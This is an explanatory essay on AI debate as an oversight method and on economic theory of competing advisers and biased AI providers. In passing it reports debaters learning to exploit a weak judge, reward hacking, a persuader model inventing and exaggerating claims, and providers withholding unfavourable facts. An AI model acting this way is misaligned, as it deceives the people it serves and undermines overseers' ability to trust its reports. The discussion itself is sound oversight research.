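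A judge who is wrong in a small share of debates can leave the debaters wrong in a much larger share. For some problems, the best cooperating debaters make *d* mistakes when the judge is perfect, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge gets *k* debates wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers directly, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term.

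These proofs establish that such problems exist, and nobody knows how common the problems are in practice. Still, the proofs count against the assumption that having AI systems oppose each other is always the best use of a judge's time.

### Human and model judges

The third premise is that the judge can settle the disputed point. By 2024, experiments had suggested that this depends heavily on what the judge can see. Akbir Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that was hidden from the judge, and found that debate helped both human and language-model judges find the right answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. In those tests, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge the question directly, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

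Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) discuss both of these experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They gave their own debaters no hidden text either. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in a pair in three turns of up to 100 words.

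The judges were 507 people in five experiments. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person chose a statement, read one exchange and chose again. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly each time.

| Experiment | Before | After the exchange | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
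| Single adviser (consultancy) | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Of these changes, only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The single adviser defended the false statement half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would have been right in 50% of cases. After these sessions, people were more confident but no more accurate.

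The result is reasonable evidence that debate corrects people's mistakes, but weaker evidence that it does so better than one adviser. In the debate group, the number of correct judges rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. That group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. It finished 9 points above the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

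Highly confident judges were right more often. Across two of the debate experiments, 61.3% of all judges were right after reading the debate, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Only 27.6% of judges were that confident. A client could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts need a second look.

Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 further experiments with language models as judges. When the researchers gave the models no particular belief to start from, the percentages were:

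| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 79 |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 was significant. Three small open models got worse, and the accuracy of one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But every judge in the table was more accurate after the debate than the human judges were. The facts were probably in these models' training data, so the debaters gave them little new information.

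To imitate mistaken people, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false belief. Debate often failed to change it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. They told each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how a model weighs these conflicting instructions, so they are poor evidence about how a model would revise a belief of its own.

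They suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in capability to benefit from their arguments, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow them. The human judges don't fit this explanation well, since the gap was presumably largest for them and they still benefited. Elasky and colleagues attribute a critic's success to a usable advantage, which does not require a gap of any particular size.

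None of these debaters had trained against their judges. Carro and colleagues mention two experiments from 2026 that did involve training. In one, training by debate led to less reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, than ordinary training on feedback from an AI model. In the other, rewards from a weaker model judge made debaters more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A judge that performs well with untrained debaters may therefore do worse with debaters trained to win.

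### Opposition or more computation

A debate also uses more computation than a single answer, which might explain the improvement. The comparison with consultancy does not rule this out, because judges in a debate read arguments from two systems rather than one. The best evidence that opposition matters comes from Elasky and colleagues' experiment on code, in which a critic helped the judge but a second unopposed adviser did not measurably help.

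A less demanding option is to ask several judges and count their votes, which Irving and colleagues had suggested as a remedy for individual bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by regrouping judgements from their human experiments. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the judges read the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Voting therefore did not help before the judges read the debate. Afterwards, individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added only 1 to 4 percentage points.

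People's accuracy barely changed when they discussed the debate among themselves, and the small increase after discussion with two models was not significant.

Discussion can make model judges less accurate. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some copies to hold the true belief and others the false one. A majority vote after the debate was right 53.8% of the time. When the copies had to discuss the question until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among panels that began with a correct majority, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

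The copies mostly gave way to the majority. In panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Being right did little to prevent this, since a lone judge with the true belief abandoned the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted it in 17.7%.

Discussion helped when the panel mixed different models and gave them different personas. Panels of seven such judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Because the researchers varied the models and personas together, it is unclear which caused the improvement. They did not test voting in mixed panels, so a simple vote might have done just as well.

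## When rival advisers reveal more than one

Since the 1980s, economists have studied when a client can learn the truth from advisers who have a stake in its decision. Their examples are mostly sellers, lobbyists and expert witnesses, but the town with its footbridge has the same problem. The theory assumes that everyone pursues their own interest skilfully, so it describes incentives rather than the abilities of any particular adviser. The results depend heavily on whether advisers can lie or can only withhold what they know.

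### A seller who can stay silent but cannot lie

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisers who can withhold facts but cannot invent them. Suppose the town needs lamps for its bridge. A lamp may last 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 years, all equally likely, and the seller has a laboratory certificate with the true figure. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, and the town pays in proportion to how long it expects the lamps to last.

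A trusting town treats silence as no news and expects the average, 3 years. Sellers of 4- and 5-year lamps show their certificates, while sellers of 1- and 2-year lamps keep quiet and earn more than their lamps are worth. A sceptical town instead asks who would keep quiet:

1. If the town paid silent sellers for 3 years, those with 4- and 5-year lamps would speak up. The remaining lamps would last 2 years on average.
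2. If it paid silent sellers for 2 years, those with 3-year lamps would speak up too, which lowers the average to 1.5.
3. If it paid for 1.5 years, those with 2-year lamps would speak up, and only 1-year lamps would remain.

So the town pays a silent seller for 1 year, and every seller with a better lamp shows the certificate. Economists call this unravelling. Vague claims don't help the seller either, because one who proves only that a lamp lasts "at least 2 years" gets paid for 2. The town learns everything from a single adviser, so a rival would add nothing.

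Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition may be unnecessary when the client is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the adviser's preferences. That is a lot to ask. The town must also know that the certificate exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers sellers whose tests sometimes come out inconclusive, so that a seller with a bad result can pass for one with no result. Say half the sellers have no usable result. If those with 1- and 2-year lamps also keep quiet, the average silent lamp lasts

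(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57 years.

That is more than 2, so they gain by keeping quiet, and unravelling stops there. Even a perfectly rational town overpays for the worst lamps.

### A rival in place of scepticism

Suppose a second lamp company can get hold of the first company's certificate and gains when the town thinks less of the first company's lamp. The town is trusting again, so it expects the lamp to last 3 years unless somebody proves otherwise. The seller will prove it if the lamp lasts 5 years, and the rival will prove it if the lamp lasts 1 year. Either way, the town learns the right figure without having thought about anyone's motives.

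This works if, whenever the client believes something false, at least one adviser can prove otherwise and gains by doing so. Milgrom and Roberts found that when advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for a sophisticated client. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough. If both companies' lamps fail in hard frost and the town has never thought about frost, both companies profit from its ignorance, and adding ten more companies with the same weakness wouldn't help.

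### Two advocates or one investigator

The lamp companies already have their evidence, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied cases where someone must search for it and the client cannot observe their effort. They found that two partisan advocates can be cheaper than one neutral investigator if pay depends on the client's decision.

Suppose the town can build at a northern site, build at a southern site, or postpone. A search for evidence in favour of one site costs the searcher $1,000 in effort and succeeds 30% of the time, whether or not the other search does. The town builds at a site if it has evidence for that site only, and postpones if it has evidence for both or neither.

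A neutral investigator earns a fee whenever the town builds. Its incentives are as follows:

1. If it searches on behalf of one site, the town builds 30% of the time.
2. If it searches on behalf of both, the town builds when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The second search adds only 12 points, because a second success cancels the first.
3. The fee must therefore be at least $1,000/0.12 = $8,333 to make the second search worthwhile. The town pays $3,500 on average for $2,000 worth of effort.

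Now suppose the town hires an advocate for each site and pays each only if its site wins. An advocate that searches wins when it finds evidence and its rival does not, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. If it does not search, it never wins. A fee of $1,000/0.21 = $4,762 is enough, and the town pays $2,000 on average for the same two searches.

If each search succeeds with probability *x*, the neutral investigator's second search adds *x*(1 − 2*x*) to the chance of a fee. This is zero at *x* = ½ and negative above it, so from ½ upward no fee will persuade the investigator to search on both sides. An advocate's chance of winning, *x*(1 − *x*), is positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, so a large enough fee can still persuade an advocate to search.

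The advantage in this example exists only because the town pays by decision. If the town could pay $3,333 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do both searches for $2,000. But a client often cannot say in advance what would count as good evidence, and training by debate also rewards debaters according to the judge's verdict. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to pay that depends on the information provided and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

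However, advocates hide evidence that hurts their case. In *Persuasion and Pricing*, Eső and Wallace (2016) modelled a buyer and a seller who collect hard evidence over time, and found that each side discloses what favours it and conceals what helps the other. Suppose the northern site floods, and each of the town's two advocates has an independent 50% chance of finding the flood records. Two honest researchers with the same chances would reveal the records 75% of the time, but the advocates would reveal them only 50% of the time, because the northern site's advocate would never mention them.

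The neutral investigator also has a reason to hide findings. When both searches succeed, which happens 9% of the time, it can still earn its fee by suppressing one finding, and the town then builds when it should have postponed.

### Committing to a disclosure rule

An adviser can also influence a client by choosing which tests to run. In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the adviser commits to a disclosure rule before it knows the facts. The rule sets the probability of each report in each possible state of the world, and the adviser cannot change the report afterwards. Kamenica (2019) explained that the outcomes are the same if the adviser publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal.

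Suppose 30% of bridge designs are sound, and the town builds if it is at least 50% sure that a design is sound. The builder commits to a test that passes every sound design and three in seven of the unsound ones. Out of 100 designs, 30 sound and 30 unsound ones pass. The town is then exactly 50% sure of each design that passed, so it builds all 60, compared with 30 under a test that passed only the sound ones. The town has heard no lies and knows how the test works, but it has gained nothing, because at 50% it is indifferent between building and not building.

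A rival who wants the project rejected changes this. When the town is 50% sure, the rival gains from any further test that might reveal a flaw. When the town is less sure, the builder gains from a test that might restore the town's confidence. One or the other has a reason to add something until the town knows the truth.

*Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) gives a general version of this condition. It concerns the beliefs at which the client is about to switch from one decision to another. If, at each of these beliefs, at least one adviser would prefer the truth to come out, every equilibrium reveals everything, whatever order the advisers speak in.

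*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that its game always has an equilibrium in which every adviser reveals everything, a weaker result that is easy to mistake for the previous one. Such an equilibrium can exist even if the advisers all want the same decision, because hiding the truth achieves nothing when the others reveal it. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, point out that these equilibria may be unconvincing because they go against the advisers' interests. Two builders who both want approval would probably end up revealing less.

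### When another adviser cannot hurt

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica let each adviser choose any test, including one tailored to its rivals' results. Greater competition then tends to reveal more. The general condition, which they identified in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), is that each adviser can, on its own, move the client to any feasible outcome that reveals more, whatever the others do.

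To see why this condition is enough, suppose that competing advisers revealed less than they would have chosen as a group. At least one of them would be better off under the group's plan and could bring it about alone by disclosing more, so the advisers were not in equilibrium. Under the same condition, adding advisers never leaves the client with strictly less information, though the information may be different.

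The condition fails if, for example, each adviser has its own laboratory and the laboratories' errors are independent, because an adviser then cannot choose a test that responds to a particular result from a rival's laboratory. In *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, Li and Norman (2018) showed by example that adding an adviser can reduce the client's information if the advisers cannot correlate their tests freely, if they speak in turn, or if they choose their tests at random.

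Their later paper has an example in which the advisers speak in turn. Suppose the town can reject a design, postpone, build with a weight limit or build without one. As it becomes more confident that the design is sound, it moves from each option to the next at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 sure. It starts out 80% sure. On its own, the first adviser would prefer to run a test that leaves the town either 50% sure or certain that the design is sound. If a second adviser speaks last, it adds no test when the town is 2/3 sure, but adds one when the town is less sure than that.

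| | Town ends up certain the design is sound | Town stays unsure |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser alone | 60% of the time | 40% of the time, at 1/2 |
| Second adviser speaks last | 40% of the time | 60% of the time, at 2/3 |

If the first adviser left the town's belief at 1/2, the second would run a test that moved it to 2/3 three times in four and to zero otherwise. The first adviser wants to avoid this, so it reveals less and stops at 2/3. The second adviser never has to say anything, but its presence leaves the town less well informed and less able to choose among its four options.

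If the first adviser speaks last instead, the town learns the whole truth. More generally, Li and Norman proved that adding an adviser who speaks before everyone else cannot make the outcome less informative. Simultaneous reports also cannot reveal less than reports given in turn, if advisers can correlate their tests and do not randomise. A client could therefore collect sealed reports before showing any adviser what the others wrote.

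This seems to count against debate, in which each side answers the other. Li and Norman also found that extra rounds of rebuttal bring almost no benefit in their model, because an adviser can disclose everything in one turn. They suggest that real debates need several rounds because of asymmetric information, or because a single argument can convey only a limited amount. AI debates have the second limit by design, because they restrict debaters to short statements a weak judge can follow.

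*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) compared one adviser with two competing ones in the laboratory. The two revealed more in total, and their clients earned more. The theory predicted that clients with two advisers would get full information, but they did not, evidently because people compete less thoroughly than the players in the model.

### When advisers can lie

All the results so far assume that advisers cannot make false statements. Economists use "cheap talk" for unverifiable claims that carry no direct penalty. Mezzetti notes that experts can say anything in cheap talk, regardless of what they know, while experts with verifiable information can disclose all or part of it but cannot invent facts. Frechette (2017) compares the rules for a single adviser who wants to persuade a client. In the basic case, cheap talk conveys no information, verifiable disclosure conveys all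 of it, and commitment to a disclosure rule conveys some.

Cheap talk can convey a little information when the adviser's interests partly match the client's. Suppose the ideal width of the bridge lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the consultant always wants it 0.1 wider than the town does. If the town believed exact figures, the consultant would add 0.1 to each. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the consultant can credibly say only whether the ideal width is above or below 0.3. The town then builds at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of the reported range. When the true ideal is 0.3, the consultant wants 0.4, which is equally far from both widths, so it has no reason to misreport whether the ideal is above or below 0.3.

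*A Model of Expertise* (2001) adds a second expert, whom the client consults after the first. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, one report from each does not reveal everything, though an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal may. Further rounds can therefore help when advisers can lie, although they add almost nothing in Li and Norman's model.

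When two experts report at the same time, the client can threaten to do something they both dislike if their reports differ. But this threat is fragile, because small measurement errors make honest reports differ too.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a question has several dimensions, two advisers can generally reveal everything, however much their interests conflict with the client's. Suppose one engineer wants the bridge much too wide but agrees with the town about its thickness, while another wants it much too thick but agrees about its width. If the town asks the first about thickness and the second about width, neither gains by lying, because each can influence only the dimension on which they agree with the town.

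The two biases must point in different directions, and the town must know what they are. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) revisited the question for cases where only some combinations of width and thickness are possible. In those cases, the engineers' reports can together describe an impossible bridge, which makes it harder to keep their answers separate.

In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested the idea with people, using a question with two dimensions that each had two possible values. Clients got more information from two advisers than from one. How much they learned depended partly on whether each adviser's interests matched the client's on one of the dimensions.

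### Opposed interests, checkable claims and silence

The results that favour rival advisers mostly rely on three conditions: the advisers want different things, the client can check what they show, and the client notices what they leave out. Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. The trusting town needed a rival because it didn't notice what an adviser left out, and Battaglini's town could do without checkable claims because it knew each engineer's bias.

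*Non-Competing Persuaders* (Wu, 2017) studies advisers who all want the same decision. A single adviser leaves the client no better off than before, as the builder did with its test. With two or more advisers whose tests are independent, there are always equilibria in which the client gains something. Independence can therefore partly substitute for opposition, even though it breaks Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition.

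*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that rivals who describe only their own offers each disclose more as their number grows, and that disclosure becomes complete in the limit. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), perfectly aligned advisers behave almost like a single adviser, but if they are even slightly uncertain about one another's preferences, the client gets the benefit of their information. The market-alignment theorem for AI providers also builds on the persuasion model.

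The condition about silence is probably the hardest of the three for a client to meet, because the client must know what an adviser could have shown. The town could ask each adviser to register its tests before running them, so that a missing result would be noticed. Noticing omissions matters most when advisers know different things, as in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), where each adviser privately observes a different part of the situation. If only the northern advocate can see the flood records, its rival cannot reveal them, however much it would gain from doing so.

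## Competing AI providers with different biases

Companies that sell AI advice are usually biased, but they are rarely direct opponents of one another. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked whether a client is safe if the companies are biased in different directions. They extended Bayesian persuasion to several AI providers that hold whole conversations with a client. They proved that the client does about as well with several biased models as with one perfectly aligned model, provided that a condition called market alignment holds.

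Their game has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a model, meaning a fixed rule for how it replies in any conversation, given what it knows.
2. The client learns how every model behaves and decides how to question each one.
3. A case comes up. All the providers see the same facts about it, and the client may know other facts.
4. The client talks to each model privately and then acts.

A provider's payoff depends only on the facts and on what the client does, so it earns nothing for being consulted or liked. A drug company that offers doctors a diagnostic model fits this description if it cares only about what they prescribe. The commitment in the first step reflects the cost of training. A company cannot retrain its model for every customer's question, so the model's weights stay fixed for a while after release.

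### Market alignment

Let u(a, y) be the value of action *a* to the client when the facts are *y*, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider *i*, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The providers satisfy market alignment with error ε if there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and all possible facts. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' goals stays within ε of the client's goal, apart from a constant. Nobody has to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

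Suppose a doctor must choose between drug X and drug Y. Each is the right one half the time, and only the two makers' models can identify which. The right drug is worth 0.7 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.4. Each model's goal gives the treatment the same value as the doctor does, but adds 0.2 when the doctor chooses its maker's drug and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. The goal of X's model is worth 0.6 when the doctor wrongly prescribes X and only 0.5 when the doctor rightly prescribes Y, so it always favors X. The goal of Y's model always favors Y. The biases cancel in a plain average of the two goals, so ε is zero.

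| | Doctor | X's maker | Y's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent, doctor picks X | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Doctor learns the truth | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

X's maker would prefer silence, but Y's maker doubles its payoff by speaking. If the doctor would have picked Y without hearing from either maker, X's maker would speak instead. A doctor who leaned towards X and had only X's model would stay at 0.55.

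*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much a single biased adviser can help a client. The client guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and the adviser wants the client to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the adviser pursues that goal optimally, its advice closes at most half the gap between the client's unaided score and a perfect one. A client who would get 6 out of 10 right alone can expect at most 8 with the advice, and gains nothing if the answers are statistically independent of one another.

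### Why every equilibrium serves the client

Let V be the client's expected payoff with a single, perfectly aligned model. The basic theorem assumes that such a model could lead the client to its best action, for instance by passing on everything it knows. The proof then takes six steps:

1. Take any equilibrium among the providers, and let E be the client's expected payoff in it.
2. Imagine that one provider switches to the perfectly aligned model. The client could ignore all the others, so it now gets at least V.
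3. It makes no difference which provider switches, because the client learns its best action either way and takes it. Every such switch leads to the same result.
4. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. So each provider gets at least as much in the equilibrium as it would after the switch.
5. The same is therefore true of the weighted average of their payoffs.
6. By market alignment, this average is at least V − c − ε after the switch and at most E − c + ε in the equilibrium. Hence V − c − ε ≤ E − c + ε, which gives

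E ≥ V − 2ε.

The argument depends heavily on the third step. If the result varied with which provider switched, each provider would be comparing the equilibrium with a different alternative, and we could learn nothing about the client by averaging those comparisons.

The theorem covers every equilibrium, whereas some results on persuasion show only that a good one exists. Rivalry between providers also has an effect that pooling their reports does not. In an example from Collina and colleagues, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge earns 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor receives the judge's payoff if the judge convicts and nothing otherwise, and the defence lawyer receives it if the judge acquits, so their payoffs add up to the judge's.

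Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer makes half of the guilty defendants indistinguishable from the innocent ones. The judge is then exactly undecided about that group and acquits everyone in it. Even after reading both reports, the judge averages 5/3 instead of 2. A prosecutor who took the defence into account would expose the guilty defendants in that group.

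### A fallible client, or a client who picks one provider

The basic theorem requires an aligned model that could lead the client to exactly the right action. In practice, a conversation might give the client only rough estimates of each action's value. A tiny difference in these estimates can then change the client's choice, so which provider the client talked to may matter after all.

The first variant deals with this by making the client less decisive. The client reports its honest estimates in every round, then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated value). When λ is large, it nearly always picks the action that looks best. With a smaller λ, similar estimates produce similar behaviour, which restores a rough version of the third step. Economists call this quantal response and use it to describe people who make mistakes. The client loses at most log(number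 of actions)/λ in expected value by choosing this way.

This variant also assumes that the client's knowledge and the providers' knowledge are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two noisy readings of the same thermometer are substitutes, but two halves of a password are not, because each half is worth more to someone who has the other.

The guarantee holds in principle but is very loose. With two actions and λ = 7, random choice causes a loss of at most 0.1. Keeping the main loss from inaccurate estimates to another 0.1 takes more than 10²³ rounds of conversation by the theorem's formula, allowing a 1% chance that the conversation fails to converge. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

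In the other variant, the client tries all the models, then consults only the one that serves it best on average. A company that contracts with a single AI supplier after a trial does roughly this. The bound is again V − 2ε, but V is now what an aligned model could achieve within the limits of the conversation, even if the client could never learn its best action. If the client were doing worse than the bound, any provider could get itself chosen by offering the aligned model, and the result would be the same whoever offered it. This argument requires the losing providers to still care about what the client does, as the maker of drug Y does when a doctor uses X's model.

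This looks like the more useful result because the client does not have to combine several biased reports or interpret what each one omits. It only has to measure which model leaves it best off, though the model must behave the same way after the trial as during it.

### Do models' preferences average out?

To test market alignment, Collina and colleagues built 100 artificial providers by rewording one prompt 100 times. On ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, the client was GPT-4.1 mini with the original prompt, which told it to judge as an ordinary person would. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the client's goal was each film's average rating.

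They fitted the weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest. With weights that add up to 1, the mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single provider's on ETHICS and about 71% lower on MovieLens. The theorem's ε is an ordinary error, so the relevant reductions are smaller, about 31% and 46% after taking square roots. A plain average did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single provider. The results were similar when the providers had more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of different film genres.

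The ETHICS test is weaker than the film-ratings test, because the same language model played the client and all the providers, while the film ratings came from real people. Collina and colleagues also used OpinionQA, which pairs people's answers to American opinion surveys with answers from nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents in each survey, the best combination of models consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did.

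All of these tests measure average error, but the theorem requires a bound on the worst error over every action and set of facts. A provider could exploit a single case where the error is large.

A separate simulation tested the competition itself, using three small payoff tables, one based on MovieLens, with up to five or six providers. Each provider began with the disclosure rule it would choose without rivals, and the client picked the best of these. The rejected providers then took turns making a better offer if that would win them the client and improve their own payoff, until no provider made a new offer.

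The client never did worse than the bound and usually did better. In a few cases its worst equilibrium matched the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the factor of 2 in general. Adding a second provider often produced most of the benefit. Competition reliably helped when market alignment roughly held but, according to the 2026 conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, did not always help when market alignment failed. The players were programs that searched a table for better moves, so the simulation checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about how companies behave.

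### One model for everyone, or one for each user

AI companies serve many clients who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, February 2026) extends the theory to many users, each of whom picks one provider. It compares personalised models, which can treat each user differently, with a common model that treats everyone alike, such as one whose weights anybody can download.

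With personalised models, a condition called weak market alignment is enough to give every user nearly what an aligned model would provide, in every equilibrium. A provider's payoff must split into separate parts, one for each user's action, and some weighted combination of the providers' parts for a given user must come close to that user's own goal. Only some of the providers have to meet this condition. The earlier proof applies to one user at a time, because a provider can improve its offer to one user without changing anything for the others.

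With a common model, the same condition can leave everyone uninformed. Suppose two towns each need to know how deep to sink a bridge's foundations. The right depth is the same for both and is equally likely to be any of 20 values. A town gets 1 for building at the right depth, 0 for building at a wrong one, and 0.1 for giving up. A guess earns 0.05 on average, so a town without information gives up.

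Two AI providers know the depth. Provider A gets 1/3 if the first town builds correctly and 2/3 if the second town gives up. Provider B has the same preferences with the towns reversed.

| | Each town | Each provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neither town learns the depth | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| Both towns learn the depth | 1 | 1/3 |

If A has to offer one model to both towns, telling the truth cuts its payoff from 2/3 to 1/3. B faces the same choice, so it is an equilibrium for both to stay silent. Full disclosure by both providers is also an equilibrium, because neither can keep a town uninformed if the other discloses. The towns may therefore do well, but competition does not guarantee it.

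When providers can personalise their models, staying silent is no longer stable, because A can raise its payoff from 2/3 to 1 by informing only the first town. B has the same incentive to inform the second town, so both end up with 1/3 and would have preferred a ban on personalisation. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, who found that firms able to charge each customer a different price may lose their profits to competition.

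A common model is safe under a stronger condition. Each provider's payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, and every user must matter to at least one provider. If the providers can also reveal everything they know, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned model. Even without full disclosure, a common model can imitate personalisation by asking users at the start who they are. Users have no reason to lie, and the question adds one round of conversation.

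A new user can leave existing users worse off. In one example, a provider gives its only user full information, for a payoff of 1. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, the first user's payoff drops to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

On OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the fitting error was 30% to 40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one. The guarantee for a common model also loses 2ε/λ, where λ measures the most weight that any provider gives a group. For the worst-covered group, 1/λ was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two models usually reduced the high figures by orders of magnitude. But even when 1/λ is 7, an ε of 0.05 lowers a guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1 by 0.7, leaving at most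 0.3.

### Biases that all providers share

Averaging removes only the biases that point in different directions. Suppose the doctor now chooses between a short and a long course of treatment. As before, each is right half the time, and the right one is worth 0.7 and the wrong one 0.4. This time both makers add 0.2 for the long course and subtract 0.2 for the short one, because they sell more pills when the doctor chooses the long course.

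Each maker gets 0.75 if both stay silent and the doctor picks the long course, but only 0.70 if the doctor learns the truth. So neither will speak, and the doctor stays at 0.55. Here ε is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, which is less than the doctor would get with no advice.

Collina and colleagues also consider providers that all try to serve the client but make random errors. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, enough of these providers will satisfy market alignment. With 10 actions, 10 possible states of the facts and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 415 as the number of providers needed to be 95% sure of this. Markets for advanced AI have far fewer providers, and models that learn from similar data are unlikely to err independently.

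Some evidence suggests that models from different companies can share a bias. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time, so no weighting of their recommendations would select an unknown brand. But a rating advantage of less than 0.1 stars for a competitor was enough to remove the bias. Shoppers lose little quality when a bias only decides between nearly equal products, but a new company may never find its first customers.

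Sometimes users can remove a bias without help from a competing provider. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models for a tendency to recommend sponsored products and found that adding a user instruction of about thirty tokens eliminated it in all of them. The instruction did not work for harmful sponsored products, which pose the greatest risk to users.

### When the client cannot know how a model behaves

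The theorem assumes that the client knows each model's rule for replying, including what the model would have said if the facts had been different, and draws the correct conclusion from every answer. This is how the doctor can tell that silence from X's maker means nothing. Real clients learn about a model from experience, other people's reviews and tests.

Personalisation makes such knowledge harder to get. If a provider offers every user a different model, a client can learn little from other users' reviews about the model it will receive. So the arrangement with the better guarantee also requires each client to do more of its own testing.

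Commitment is a further problem. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model suits today's fixed weights better than agents that remember and adapt. A provider that can change its behaviour after the client has chosen is in a situation closer to cheap talk, where advisers can say anything. In *Verification Required* (2026), a Grok 4.1 model trying to persuade a GPT-5 model invented and exaggerated far more when there was no constraint on credibility. Under disclosure rules, it mostly stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. This comparison covers a single pair of models, but the economic theory predicts the same shift from lying to omission.

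### Information that only one provider holds

As with the northern site's flood records, no rival can reveal a trial that only drug X's maker has seen. The 2026 theorem covers providers that know different things, but it then guarantees the client only what an aligned adviser could achieve with the information that all the relevant providers have in common. That information doesn't include the trial, so the theorem can hold even if the client never learns of it.

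*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* gives a simple example in which competition fails because of private knowledge. Two sellers each know only whether their own product is good, and all four combinations are equally likely. The buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a bad one, and can choose not to buy. If both sellers are honest, the buyer picks a good product when there is one and tosses a coin when both are good, so each seller makes a sale 37.5% of the time.

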